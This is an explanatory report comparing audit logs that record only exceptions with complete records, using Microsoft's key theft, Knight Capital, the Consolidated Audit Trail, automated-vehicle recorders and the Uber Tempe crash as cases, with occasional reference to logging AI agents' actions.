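The Cyber Safety Review Board recommended that cloud companies stop charging extra for detailed security logs. It wanted them to log all access to customers' business data, including access by the companies themselves, show customers those logs at no extra charge, and keep them for at least six months by default.

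Microsoft promised the event to customers of its standard audit product in July 2023. Practical 365's *Microsoft’s Glacial Progress to Improve Purview Audit* (2023) criticized the fact that they would have to wait until June 2024. CISA dates the rollout from September 2023 to June 2024. The default retention period also increased to 180 days, which roughly meets the Board's minimum. That would cover a six-week intrusion discovered promptly, but not the start of one that went unnoticed for seven months.

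Microsoft's *MC711333* warned customers in January 2024 that, even after the rollout, a mailbox might not record the new events if an administrator had ever changed its audit settings, until someone reset or updated those settings. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Finally Delivers Promised Audit Events to Purview Audit Standard Tenants* (2024) welcomed the events but criticised the need for this manual work.

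As of January 2025, some small-business licences still did not have auditing on by default, according to CISA. No customer automatically got a record of mailbox search terms either. Such a record could help explain why an intruder broke in, since search terms suggest what they were after. But when an administrator turns it on for a type of user, Microsoft stops automatically adding new audit events for that type, so some of those events may go unrecorded.

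In October 2025 NVISO reported that it often found the general audit log switched off at organisations it investigated, although it should have been on by default since 2019. By 2026 Microsoft listed MailItemsAccessed as part of its standard audit product, on by default for its main enterprise licences. Anyone relying on it still needs to check that it is running.

### The theft that left no record

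The mail log revealed the intrusion because its entries showed an unfamiliar application reading mail with apparently valid permission. They did not show how the intruders had obtained that permission, which could have come from a stolen password or a compromised device. Microsoft assumed something of the kind until 26 June, when it found that the intruders' tokens were signed with the old consumer key. By then, British investigators acting on Microsoft's early advice had spent two days collecting victims' devices.

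How the group got the key is still unknown. Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses, including one that involved a quantum computer. In September 2023 it announced that the most probable source was a crash dump, a copy of a program's memory saved when the program fails, which the group could have reached through an engineer's account. Microsoft soon realised that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but it did not publish a correction until March 2024. CISA dates the theft to late 2021, but the Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that Microsoft did not know how or when it happened, because it did not have the logs to find out.

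More detailed mail logs would not have filled this gap, because the theft took place in a different system and possibly years earlier. Records of tokens being issued, another permitted operation, could have exposed the forgeries without a baseline of normal behaviour. The Board describes how Google, where possible, records each token in a database when issuing it. A token missing from the database can then be identified as a forgery even if its signature is valid, but only if the database is complete.

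To address the theft of the signing key, the Board recommended that cloud companies log all access to their signing keys and keep the records for as long as each key is in use, plus at least two years. Microsoft created the stolen key in 2016 and revoked it in 2023, so under that rule the company would have had seven years of records to search when the State Department contacted it.

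## Financial records: ledgers, Knight Capital and the market-wide order trail

A ledger, the book in which a business records its transactions, is nearly the opposite of an exception-only log. It contains every transaction that went through and usually leaves out the ones that didn't. Suppose a bank declines a customer's card twice in a shop and accepts it on the third try for $40. The bank's ledger gains one entry, for $40. The bank may record the two refusals in a separate fraud-detection system, but it leaves them out of the accounts because no money moved. Similarly, if an intruder guessed a password after many failures, a record built like a ledger would keep only the successful login.

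Bookkeepers record every transaction because the accounts have to add up. An account that opens the month with $10,000, takes in $3,000 and pays out $1,200 must close at $11,800. If a bookkeeper left out the routine payments, the entries would usually not match the closing balance. Security logs usually have no such total to check against, so if a log listed only refusals, nobody could tell from it that 10,000 successful file reads were missing.

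Double-entry books can balance even when a transaction is missing. Each transaction is recorded twice, as a debit to one account and an equal credit to another, so leaving out both entries keeps the totals equal. Accountants catch such omissions by reconciliation, which means comparing the ledger with records that other people keep, such as a bank statement. This works because the other party to a payment has its own reasons for recording it. When an AI agent reads a file, there is usually no other party with a reason to keep a record that could be compared with the agent's log.

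### What US stockbrokers must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, made these habits legal requirements for stockbrokers. Its Rule 17a-3 lists the records a broker must make, and Rule 17a-4 sets how long and in what form the broker must keep them.

Rule 17a-3 requires brokers to keep an itemised daily record of all purchases and sales of securities, as WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022) explains. Brokers must also keep ledgers for each customer's account and records of the securities they hold or owe. The rule also requires a memorandum of each customer order, executed or not, with its terms, the time it arrived and any change or cancellation. If a customer orders 500 shares and cancels a minute later, the order never appears in the accounts, but the broker still has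 a record of it. Under Rule 17a-4, brokers keep the daily record and the ledgers for six years and the order memoranda for three.

Until 2023, brokers that stored these records electronically had to use a format that nobody could rewrite or erase. They can still use that format, or they can use a system that keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail of every modification and deletion, according to FINRA (2022), the industry body that supervises US brokers. SEC staff say in their answers to brokers' questions that the system must also allow someone to re-create the original record. For example, if a clerk corrects a trade from 5,000 shares to 500, the system can display 500 as long as it keeps the original figure and the time of the change. The SEC added this option partly so that brokers could comply using systems they already used for business.

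The audit-trail option protects only the final versions of records that the rules already require. WilmerHale gives the example of the daily record of purchases and sales. The audit trail must cover that record, but it need not cover each version of the information as trades come in during the day. An investigator could therefore detect that someone had tampered with the record of yesterday's trades, but might be unable to tell what running total was on a manager's screen at 9:45 when the manager decided to let trading continue.

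### Complete records, selective reading

A large company's ledger contains far more entries than an auditor could check. US auditing standards deal with this by requiring auditors to test a selection of journal entries for signs that managers have manipulated the accounts. A journal entry is the basic record of a change to the ledger, with its date, amount and the accounts it affects. The standards list warning signs such as:

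- entries in accounts that the company seldom uses
- entries by people who don't normally make them
- entries at the end of a reporting period with little or no explanation
- round numbers

Before choosing which entries to test, an auditor needs to know that the set is complete, and can check by adding the entries to the opening balances and comparing the result with the closing balances. The auditor then compares the selected entries with invoices, contracts and bank records. In a company with two million entries, perhaps 300 would match at least one of the warning signs, and the auditor might test 60. If one of the 60 was false, the auditor could search the full set for other entries by the same person. That would be impossible if the company had recorded only the entries that its software flagged as suspicious.

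Accounting fraud often consists entirely of entries that the system accepted. In 2002, internal auditors at WorldCom, a US telephone company, found entries that had moved ordinary running costs into asset accounts, which inflated its profits. The company initially put the total at about $3.8 billion. Senior finance staff had ordered the entries, so the accounting software did not reject them. Even a complete record exposes fraud only if someone checks the right entries, and WorldCom's outside auditor had not caught these.

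Reviewers can manage a full record by reading it selectively, but this doesn't reduce the cost of storing it or the risk to privacy. Both problems are prominent in the dispute over the US stock market's audit trail.

### Knight Capital: 97 emails and four million trades

On 1 August 2012, faulty automated software at Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, sent millions of unwanted orders that the firm's controls let through. Knight accounted for about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares. The main public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement order whose findings Knight neither admitted nor denied.

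Knight's automated router, SMARS, received "parent" orders from other parts of the firm's trading system and sent smaller "child" orders to exchanges to fill them. The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when it had filled the parent order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

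In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a new trading programme at the New York Stock Exchange. Its developers wrote code to replace Power Peg and reused the flag (a yes-or-no marker on an order) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician then copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no procedure requiring a second person to check.

When flagged orders arrived on 1 August, seven servers handled them correctly. The eighth started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders regardless of how many shares it had already bought or sold. Over about 45 minutes, 212 parent orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares. That is almost 1,500 trades a second and about 19,000 for each parent order. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 stocks and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it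 did not own in the other 74. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Knight's controls permitted the runaway orders. Knight capped the price of parent orders, but the cap did not apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction, as these 212 were. The router had no check comparing outgoing orders with incoming ones. The surplus trades went into an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could stop trading.

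Knight's systems produced warnings before the losses. Between about 8:01 a.m. and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent 97 automated emails to a group of employees. The emails referred to SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". They concerned separate orders, meant for pre-market trading, but the same mistake on the eighth server caused the error. Knight had not designed the messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived.

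Knight called these emails "BNET rejects", so a log that records only exceptions would probably have kept them. The table compares the facts an investigator could have established from the emails with those available from the records of permitted orders and trades.

| Question | The 97 warning emails | Records of permitted orders and trades |
|---|---|---|
| What happened? | A router error involving Power Peg | Which orders Knight sent, and 4 million trades in 154 stocks |
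| In what order? | The error had appeared by 8:01 a.m. | When each order and trade took place |
| Under whose authority? | Nothing about the 212 orders | The customer orders that triggered the trading, and how far the trades exceeded them |
| With what effect? | Nothing, because the losses had not begun | Knight's holdings, its losses and its share of trading in each stock |
| Why? | A strong clue, the name of a function that Knight no longer used | The router kept trading after filling the orders, but not what had gone wrong in its code |

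The emails are better evidence about responsibility than the trades. They show that Knight had almost an hour and a half of warning, and the SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring such messages could have prevented the incident. They also point more directly to the faulty code, which is a strength of records of exceptions. An engineer who had only the trades would have taken longer to find it.

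But someone with only the emails would not know that any harm had followed. The trading records also show that the harm extended beyond Knight. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than a fifth of the volume and contributed to price moves of over 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading and the price moved by over 10%. Some other investors got worse prices than they otherwise would have, and some got better ones.

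Neither set of records fully explains the failure without the history of the software, including the counter that Knight had moved seven years earlier and the server that the technician had missed. A company that logged every trade but not which code was running on each server might never find out what caused the trades.

Even good records did not help Knight much at the time. Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but the account they were watching combined trades from several sources, so they could not quickly tell where the trades had come from. The monitoring tool did not show the limits, and it lagged when trading was heavy. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and further orders then triggered Power Peg on those servers too.

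Broker rules required Knight to record its orders and trades, so it could not have chosen to keep only its warnings. The exchanges and the firms on the other side of the trades had their own records of all 4 million executions. Knight paid $12 million to settle the SEC's first case under its rule on brokers' access to the markets (SEC, 2013).

### The 2010 flash crash: many records, no single trail

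Investigators knew whose orders to examine in the Knight incident, but not in the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within minutes, temporarily wiping out nearly $1 trillion in market value, according to CNA's *Wall Street regulator proposes to take control of market surveillance tool*. Thousands of firms had been trading on many exchanges and private trading systems, and the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, had to work out what had happened from the resulting records.

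Twelve days after the crash, CFTC and SEC staff published *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Their final report came out on 30 September, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, which was 147 days after the crash. Thomases writes in *A Step in the Right Direction* that dozens of regulators took four months to untangle a few hours of trading by high-speed firms. The regulators had to combine audit trails that the exchanges and FINRA kept separately, and found some of the data mismatched, inaccurate or inaccessible.

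The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older sources of trading data and their gaps. Brokers supplied trade data on request through a system called electronic blue sheets. These data identify customers but cover only executed trades, so they omit changed, rerouted or cancelled orders. FINRA's Order Audit Trail System tracked orders, but in May 2010 it did not yet cover shares listed on the New York Stock Exchange. The sources also lacked common identifiers, which made it hard to establish that an order leaving one firm was the same order that arrived at another.

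The final report gave a central role to an automated program that a fund manager used to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. When other traders began rapidly passing contracts among themselves, volume rose and the program sold faster. As with Knight, the market's systems accepted the orders. An investigator could see the selling in records of those orders, but would have to get the instruction behind it from the firm or its broker.

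A later case showed why records of cancelled orders matter. In 2015 US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the same futures market, including on the day of the crash. Sarao had used software to place large sell orders that he intended to cancel, which is known as spoofing. The software changed or replaced those orders more than 19,000 times that day. He pleaded guilty in 2016, though how much he contributed to the crash is disputed. A record of completed trades would omit the orders he cancelled before anyone could trade against them.

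### Rule 613 and the Consolidated Audit Trail

The SEC proposed a single audit trail for the US stock and options markets on 26 May 2010, less than three weeks after the crash. The proposal came so quickly that it probably drew on earlier work, but the crash strengthened the case for it. When the SEC adopted the measure as Rule 613 in July 2012, it called its existing data systems "outdated and inadequate", according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts the Consolidated Audit Trail Rule*. It expected the new system to help it investigate insider trading and manipulation, and reconstruct broad market events accurately and promptly. The SEC published the full text of the rule, *Consolidated Audit Trail* (2012), in the Federal Register on the day of Knight's failure, by coincidence.

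Rule 613 required the exchanges and FINRA to build the system together, and building it took much longer than either reconstruction. The SEC's *Rule 613 (Consolidated Audit Trail)* records that they submitted a plan in September 2014. The Commission approved a plan in 2016, but they did not report the system fully in place until July 2024, more than 14 years after the crash.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) receives reports from brokers and exchanges of these events:

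- a customer or firm originates an order, or a broker receives it
- a firm routes the order to another firm or an exchange
- the recipient receives the routed order
- someone changes the order
- someone cancels it
- an exchange or firm executes it

Nearly all of these operations are permitted. The table shows how a pension fund's hypothetical order to buy 1,000 shares passes through two brokers and reaches two exchanges.

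| Event | Who reports it | Time on the reporter's clock | In trade-only data? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker A receives the order | Broker A | 10:00:00.000 | No |
| Broker A routes it to Broker B | Broker A | 10:00:00.020 | No |
| Broker B receives it | Broker B | 10:00:00.005 | No |
| Broker B sends 600 shares to Exchange X and 400 to Exchange Y | Broker B | 10:00:00.010 | No |
| Exchange X executes the 600 | Exchange X | 10:00:00.027 | Yes |
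| Broker B cuts the order at Exchange Y to 200 | Broker B | 10:00:00.300 | No |
| Broker B cancels the remaining 200 | Broker B | 10:00:00.700 | No |

When the events are sorted by time, Broker B appears to receive the order 15 milliseconds before Broker A sends it, because Broker B's clock is slightly slow. The CAT plan allows brokers' clocks to differ from official time by up to 50 milliseconds for electronic orders, so two brokers' clocks can be up to 100 milliseconds apart. At the rate Knight was trading, it would make about 150 trades in that time.

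The CAT links reports through shared identifiers, in what the SEC's concept release calls a "daisy chain". Each firm reports identifiers for the order, and when one firm transfers the order to another, both report the same identifier for the transfer. The central system matches these and assigns a single number to the whole chain. An investigator can then follow the order from the pension fund to the cancellation even though the clocks disagree.

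Linking puts the events of one order in sequence, but it can't establish which of two unrelated orders came first. That can be the central question in a front-running case, where someone trades ahead of an order they know will move the price. If the two orders went through different brokers a few milliseconds apart, the answer depends on how closely the brokers' clocks agree.

Having both firms report each transfer also helps check that the records are complete, much like reconciling two ledgers. If Broker A reports sending an order and Broker B has no record of receiving it, the central system can detect the gap. This is a significant advantage over a log that one organisation keeps about itself. But it adds reports, and the SEC has asked whether to narrow the requirement, according to Mondaq's *The CAT’s Ninth Life*.

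The CAT covers shares and listed options but not futures. If the events of May 2010 happened again, regulators could follow the share orders much more easily, but they would need other records to trace the $4.1 billion futures sale and Sarao's cancelled orders. The CAT would also have helped little in explaining Knight's failure. It would have shown child orders vastly exceeding their parent orders, but it doesn't record a firm's internal warning emails or the code on its servers.

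### Cost, privacy and legality

The strongest practical objection to the CAT is its cost. In 2016 the SEC estimated that running it would cost about $55.8 million a year. The exchanges and FINRA initially approved a budget of more than $248 million for 2025, and their budget for 2026 was about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate.

The SEC's concept release attributes much of the increase in cost to the volume of trading. The original plan expected about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT took in 154 trillion events in 2024. Price quotes for options grew especially fast, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to 243.8 billion a day in March 2025. Dividing the 2025 budget by the 2024 volume gives about $1.60 per million events, compared with about $3.80 per million in the original estimate. The comparison is rough because the two figures may not count records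 the same way, but it suggests that the CAT cost more than planned because the market generated far more events, even though each one cost less to handle.

Anyone planning to log every action of an automated system faces the same risk. Software can increase the number of recordable events many times over in a few years, and the person who chose which events to record may not control how many there are. Most option quotes never lead to a trade, but dropping them from the log would remove data that a regulator would check for some kinds of manipulation.

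It is harder to judge whether the CAT is worth its cost. CNA reports that the SEC used CAT data in a case over an alleged $47 million front-running scheme. One case of that size would not cover a year's budget, but the benefits also include faster investigations and deterrence, which are hard to value in dollars.

The organizations that operate the CAT defend the need for it. The exchanges told the SEC in June 2026 that there was "no realistic fallback" (Corso, 2026, *SEC Urged To Adopt CAT To Fix Market Surveillance Tool*). FINRA (2026) also argued that the CAT plays an essential role in supporting oversight and market integrity. FINRA has an interest in the outcome because its subsidiary runs the CAT, but the SEC likewise says that no other source gives regulators order-level information across markets.

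Privacy critics object to a central government-mandated record of what private investors buy and sell, and such a record would also be valuable to thieves. The SEC has responded by removing personal details in stages. In 2020 it exempted social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers from reporting. In February 2025 it also exempted the names, addresses and birth years of people in the United States. The SEC's *Exemption From The Requirement To Report Certain Personally Identifiable Information* (2025) explains that thieves who obtained these details could impersonate customers and get into their accounts. An amendment in January 2026 made the exemptions permanent, extended them to foreign customers and companies, and let the operators delete the details the CAT already held.

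The CAT still gives each customer an anonymous number that stays the same across brokers. A regulator can use it to find, for example, that one customer bought the same stock through four brokers the day before a takeover. To learn the customer's name, the regulator must ask a broker separately. This adds a delay and relies on the broker's records being accurate, but it also means that anyone who stole the central database would get trades without names. Few questions in a market reconstruction require a name at the outset, so the loss to investigators seems modest.

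The CAT also faces legal challenges, both to the system itself and to how the SEC made the industry pay for it. A class action in Texas disputes the SEC's authority to require such a system at all, and in February 2026 the court extended a pause in the case until July. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's 2023 funding order, which had allowed exchanges to pass their costs on to brokers. The SEC approved a revised funding model on 16 March 2026 in its *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), and a brokers' association challenged that in court eight days later.

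In December 2025, the CAT's operators proposed changes that they expected to save $55 million to $73 million a year, according to the law firm Katten. The SEC (2026) approved a cost-savings amendment on 27 March 2026 and said it would preserve the CAT's core regulatory functions. The Commission had also dropped a requirement to link orders with public price data. Regulators still receive both, but anyone who wants to know what prices were displayed when a firm sent an order has to match them separately.

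On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the CAT. It would replace Rule 613 with a new Rule 17a-26, under which exchanges and brokers would report substantially the same information directly to the SEC or a contractor. Congress would fund the SEC's costs. The SEC (2026) says earlier changes have helped cut projected annual operating costs by more than $100 million. The public can comment until 25 January 2027, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026).

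The proposal is less drastic than abolishing the CAT, as the conservative policy plan Project 2025 had demanded. It also adopts much of what the securities industry wanted. SIFMA, the brokers' trade association, blames flaws in funding and governance for insular decisions and large cost overruns in *It’s Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*. Congressional funding would address brokers' complaint that they pay for a system they don't control, but it would make the CAT dependent on annual budgets. It would not by itself resolve the objection to the government collecting investors' trades, since the data would go directly to the government.

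The proposed rule would extend some clock requirements to the exchanges and FINRA for the first time and require firms to keep what they report for at least three years, according to National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in*. It would also write existing exemptions into the rule. Mondaq lists several, most of them still temporary in early 2026, including exemptions for spoken activity on exchange floors and for some links between customers' orders and the combined orders that brokers send for them. Without such a link, a regulator can see that a broker bought 50,000 shares and that ten customers ordered shares that morning, but may have to ask the broker which customers the purchase was for.

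## Automated vehicles: recorders that keep handovers and crashes

The legally required record in an automated car can omit nearly everything the car does, whereas a stockbroker must record every order. The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane-keeping systems, which steer, brake and accelerate without further input from the driver. They can work at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic. Every car with such a system must have a recorder, called a data storage system for automated driving, which mostly logs handovers between car and driver, emergencies, failures and collisions.

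### What Regulation 157 requires

The regulation lists 16 kinds of event:

- the driver switches the system on
- the system switches off, because the driver used its off switch, the steering wheel, the accelerator or the brake
- the system asks the driver to take over, for any of eight reasons, such as an approaching motorway exit, roadworks, a fault or a driver who has left the seat
- the system reduces or suppresses the driver's input
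- an emergency manoeuvre starts or ends (two events)
- the system begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", for example because the driver has ignored a request to take over
- the system or the vehicle has a severe failure (two events)
- the car detects a collision, or something triggers its separate crash recorder (two events)
- a lane change starts, ends or is aborted (three events)
- the car starts or finishes deliberately crossing a lane marking (two events)

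Each entry gives the kind of event, the reason where there is one, the date, and the time in hours, minutes and seconds. The time may be wrong by up to a second, but the recorder must preserve the order of events that have the same timestamp. An investigator must also be able to identify the software version that was running. That would have been useful at Knight Capital, where one of eight servers was running old code.

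When the recorder is full, new entries overwrite the oldest. A footnote in the regulation equates 2,500 time stamps with about six months of use, or roughly 14 a day. The entries must survive a crash as severe as those in standard crash tests, and anyone with legal access must be able to read them through the car's diagnostic port.

This is close to an exception-only log, but it also records a permitted operation, switching the system on. A request to take over is an escalation because it passes the driving to a person. The list omits ordinary steering and braking and everything the sensors detect. A manoeuvre counts as an emergency only if the car could not avoid a collision by braking at less than 5 metres per second squared, about half of what a car can manage on a dry road. If a car often detected traffic late and braked at 4 metres per second squared, the log would not show it.

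Unusually, the recorder has to keep the start and end of a completed lane change only if an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a crash-recorder trigger follows within 30 seconds. It must also keep the start if the driver overrides the system within five seconds. A manufacturer could comply by holding each lane change in temporary memory and discarding it if none of these events follows. This preserves some permitted operations that led up to an exception without storing thousands of uneventful ones, but only if 30 seconds is long enough.

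The events have changed little since this version took effect in January 2023. According to *UN R157* (2022) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, the first supplement tied the entry for an aborted lane change to the manoeuvre itself rather than to the whole procedure, which begins with the indicator. The Council of the EU listed Regulation 157 among many regulations that might be modified again in June 2026.

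Regulation 157 defines the recorder as a way to establish how the system and the driver interacted, which in practice means establishing who was driving. If a driver blames the car for a collision, the record might show that the car issued a takeover request at 12:03:10, the driver braked at 12:03:14 and the collision happened at 12:03:18. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that in Great Britain, if the record showed that the automated system was in control, the company behind it would be legally liable rather than the person in the car. The UN working group on these recorders put monitoring safety and identifying when the system was in control ahead of liability, according to minutes reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs.

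### Crash recorders and flight recorders

The separate crash recorder, or event data recorder, keeps more detail over a much shorter time. It takes readings continuously but overwrites them within seconds unless a crash triggers it to save them. US rules don't require cars to have a recorder, but any recorder fitted must save 15 items, including seat-belt use and air-bag timing. Only three describe the approach to the crash: speed, throttle and whether the brake was on.

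*Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US road-safety regulator NHTSA, increased the required readings before a crash from two a second for five seconds to ten a second for 20 seconds, which raises the total for each measurement from ten to about 200. At 45 mph, a car travels about 10 metres between readings at the old rate and 2 metres at the new one.

US airline rules require aircraft flight recorders to run continuously from the start of the take-off roll to the end of the landing roll, rather than only when an event triggers them.

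| Recorder | When it saves data | What it must keep | How far back the record goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation 157 recorder | When a listed event occurs | The event, reason, date and time, with the software version identifiable | About six months, or 2,500 time stamps |
| US crash recorder, old rule | In a crash | 15 items | 5 seconds before the crash |
| US crash recorder, new rule | In a crash | 15 items | 20 seconds before the crash |
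| Flight data recorder on a newer US airliner | Throughout the flight | At least 88 measurements | At least the last 25 hours of operation |

The flight recorder logs whether the autopilot is on, so it captures the handovers that a Regulation 157 recorder would keep, along with the aircraft's speed, height, attitude and control positions before and after each one. Because the record is continuous, an investigator can look for a problem that began an hour before anyone noticed it. A continuous record takes much less storage for an aircraft than for an automated car, because the car's cameras and laser sensors produce far more data than the flight recorder's 88 measurements.

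Crash recorders can miss collisions with pedestrians and cyclists. Chen and Hynd point out that the recorders typically save data only when a crash is severe enough to deploy the air bags, and these collisions may not be. The recorders also collect little that would identify the crash. The UN's rules for them, published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, leave out the location, date, time and any information about the driver.

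If a car has both recorders, Regulation 157 requires that an investigator be able to retrieve the handover events from the 30 seconds before a crash trigger along with the crash data. National law may require the manufacturer to replace the clock time of each event with the number of seconds before the trigger. This protects the driver's privacy and preserves the order of events.

### The Tempe crash

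On 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a modified Volvo, had Uber's experimental driving software and an operator in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

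Uber gave the investigators records of the car's entire 39 minutes on public roads, including sensor data, how the software interpreted those data, and video of the road and the operator. Uber had recorded much of this to develop the software. Regulation 157 did not yet exist and would not have covered a test car on a city street, but its list of events can be compared with what the investigators found.

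The software classed each object it detected as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicycle or "other". It used the object's class and earlier positions to predict its path. Whenever the class changed, the software ignored the earlier positions and started again. It treated "other" objects as stationary.

| Time before impact | What the investigators found | Would a Regulation 157 record have kept it? |
|---|---|---|
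| 19 min 25 s | The system warned that it was disengaging, and the operator took control three seconds later | Yes, as a request to take over and a deactivation |
| 19 min 12 s | The operator switched the system back on | Yes, as an activation |
| Last 3 min | The operator looked down towards the centre console 23 times | No |
| 5.6 s | Radar detected the woman, and the system classed her as a vehicle | No |
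| 5.2 to 2.5 s | Her class changed repeatedly between "other", vehicle and bicycle, and the system predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane | No |
| 1.5 s | The system classed her as "other", found her partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her | No |
| 1.2 s | The system classed her as a bicycle, recognised an emergency and held back from braking for one second | No, because it had not started a manoeuvre |
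| 0.2 s | The system sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Possibly, as a request to take over or a manoeuvre |
| 0.02 s | The operator turned the steering wheel, which switched the system off | Yes, as a steering override |
| 0 s | The car hit the woman at 39 mph | Yes, if the car detected the collision, but not the speed |

The handover record would have shown that the system had been driving for 19 minutes and that the operator overrode it just before the crash. An override 0.02 seconds before impact could have had the same time stamp as one 0.9 seconds before, so a reader might have thought that the operator had time to avoid the woman, or even steered into her. The operator was strictly in control at the moment of impact, but that is little evidence of who was driving while the danger developed.

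The record would also have omitted the main technical reasons for the crash. The software detected the woman in good time and kept tracking her, but it never classed her as a pedestrian. Each time it reclassified her, it dropped her earlier positions from its calculations, so it couldn't determine that she was walking steadily across the road. When it detected the emergency, avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. Uber had also built in a one-second delay before emergency braking because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The software didn't alert the operator when the delay began.

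Uber later changed the software to remember an object's earlier positions when the object's classification changed. The company also let the car brake as hard as the limit permitted to reduce the force of a collision it couldn't avoid. Engineers with only a record of handovers and crashes would have had little reason to examine either feature.

It also would not have kept the best evidence about the operator. The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because of distraction by a mobile phone, and that Uber's poor safety procedures contributed. The evidence for the distraction came largely from a camera facing the operator. Its video showed the operator looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving. A handover record could show that someone was responsible for supervising the car, but not whether that person was doing so.

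More detailed records also let Volvo test what might have happened with its own emergency braking, which Uber's system had automatically turned off. Volvo used the car's known speed and position, and video of the woman, to simulate 20 variations of her path with the braking turned on. The simulated car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. Volvo assumed perfect sensors and a constant walking speed, so the real system might have done worse.

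Uber's logs showed that the software changed its classification of the woman, but not why it classified the image-like data from the laser sensor as a vehicle at one moment and a bicycle at another. Investigators also needed Uber to explain the purpose of the one-second delay. A small communication lag left it unclear whether the car had begun its planned slowdown before the operator turned the wheel.

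Video alone would also have been misleading. The woman became visible in the forward-facing recordings only about two seconds before impact, 3.6 seconds after radar had detected her. Investigators who visited the road at the same time of night could see considerably better than the video suggested.

Most of the evidence about Uber's software came from Uber, so an independent source was valuable. Volvo's built-in modules had saved between 8 and 15 seconds of data from around the impact, and their measurements of the car's movement agreed with Uber's. The modules did not record how Uber's software had classified the woman. A standard crash recorder might have saved nothing. US rules set the trigger for a recording at a change in speed of about 5 mph within 0.15 seconds, but the car was still travelling at 37 mph 0.7 seconds after impact, and the air bags did not deploy.

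### What the rules require in 2026

Many new US cars are still allowed to follow the old crash-recorder rule because the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal, published a delay to the 20-second requirement in May. Only a quarter of a manufacturer's applicable vehicles will have to comply in the year from September 2028. All of them must comply from September 2031, with separate terms for small manufacturers, according to TÜV Rheinland's *USA*. The UN working group has chosen ten readings a second over two for the next version of its own crash-recorder rules, according to notes on GlobalAutoRegs. Manufacturers objected to the burden, but regulators wanted the detail to reconstruct accidents.

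A broader UN regulation, not yet in force, would cover automated driving systems in general, including cars with no driver. The UN's vehicle-rules forum adopted it on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The United Nations (2026) notified member countries of the draft, provisionally numbered 185, on 30 July, and they can block it if more than a fifth of them object within six months. For now, Regulation 157 remains the UN's rule for automated lane-keeping, and its short list of events still applies.

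The new regulation will require a data storage system that records safety-relevant data, according to UN News (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document* describes a record that combines a list of events much like Regulation 157's with a series of measurements around a trigger such as a collision. These measurements include the car's movement and information from its sensors. A drafting proposal on GlobalAutoRegs would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after.

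In Tempe, a seven-second window would have covered everything from the first radar detection, 5.6 seconds before impact. Images would have shown the woman crossing, though perhaps only for the last two seconds. To explain the car's behaviour, an investigator would also have needed the software's changing classifications. In February 2026, the working group approved definitions for recording "detected objects". These could help if the recorder stores each object's class often enough to catch a change that lasts a tenth of a second. The window would still have been too short to capture most of the operator's glances at the phone.

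Chen and Hynd, who advised the British government on the specification, describe the measurements as a way to compare what the system did with what its manufacturer said it would do. To limit the recording burden on manufacturers, they separated essential data from data that would be nice to have. Guidance for the new regulation makes it easiest to check who was in control. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a car with controls for a human driver should be able to show on its own display when someone switched the system on or off. The other data would be available through a standard electronic interface.

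Near misses are harder to capture because the recorder needs a rule for recognising them. In March 2026 the UN working group was still discussing what should count as one. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times before the crash. If the software had misclassified another pedestrian on one of those trips, and that person had stepped back in time, a recorder triggered only by a collision or an emergency manoeuvre would have kept no record of the mistake.

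## Experiments on discarding log entries before an investigation

After a real incident, it is usually hard to tell what a log with fewer entries would have missed. Computer-security researchers can test this by staging an attack on a machine that records nearly everything, deleting entries from the log by a fixed rule, and comparing what remains with the original. Their logs record system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system to read a file, start another program or send data over a network. Nearly all of the entries record permitted operations.

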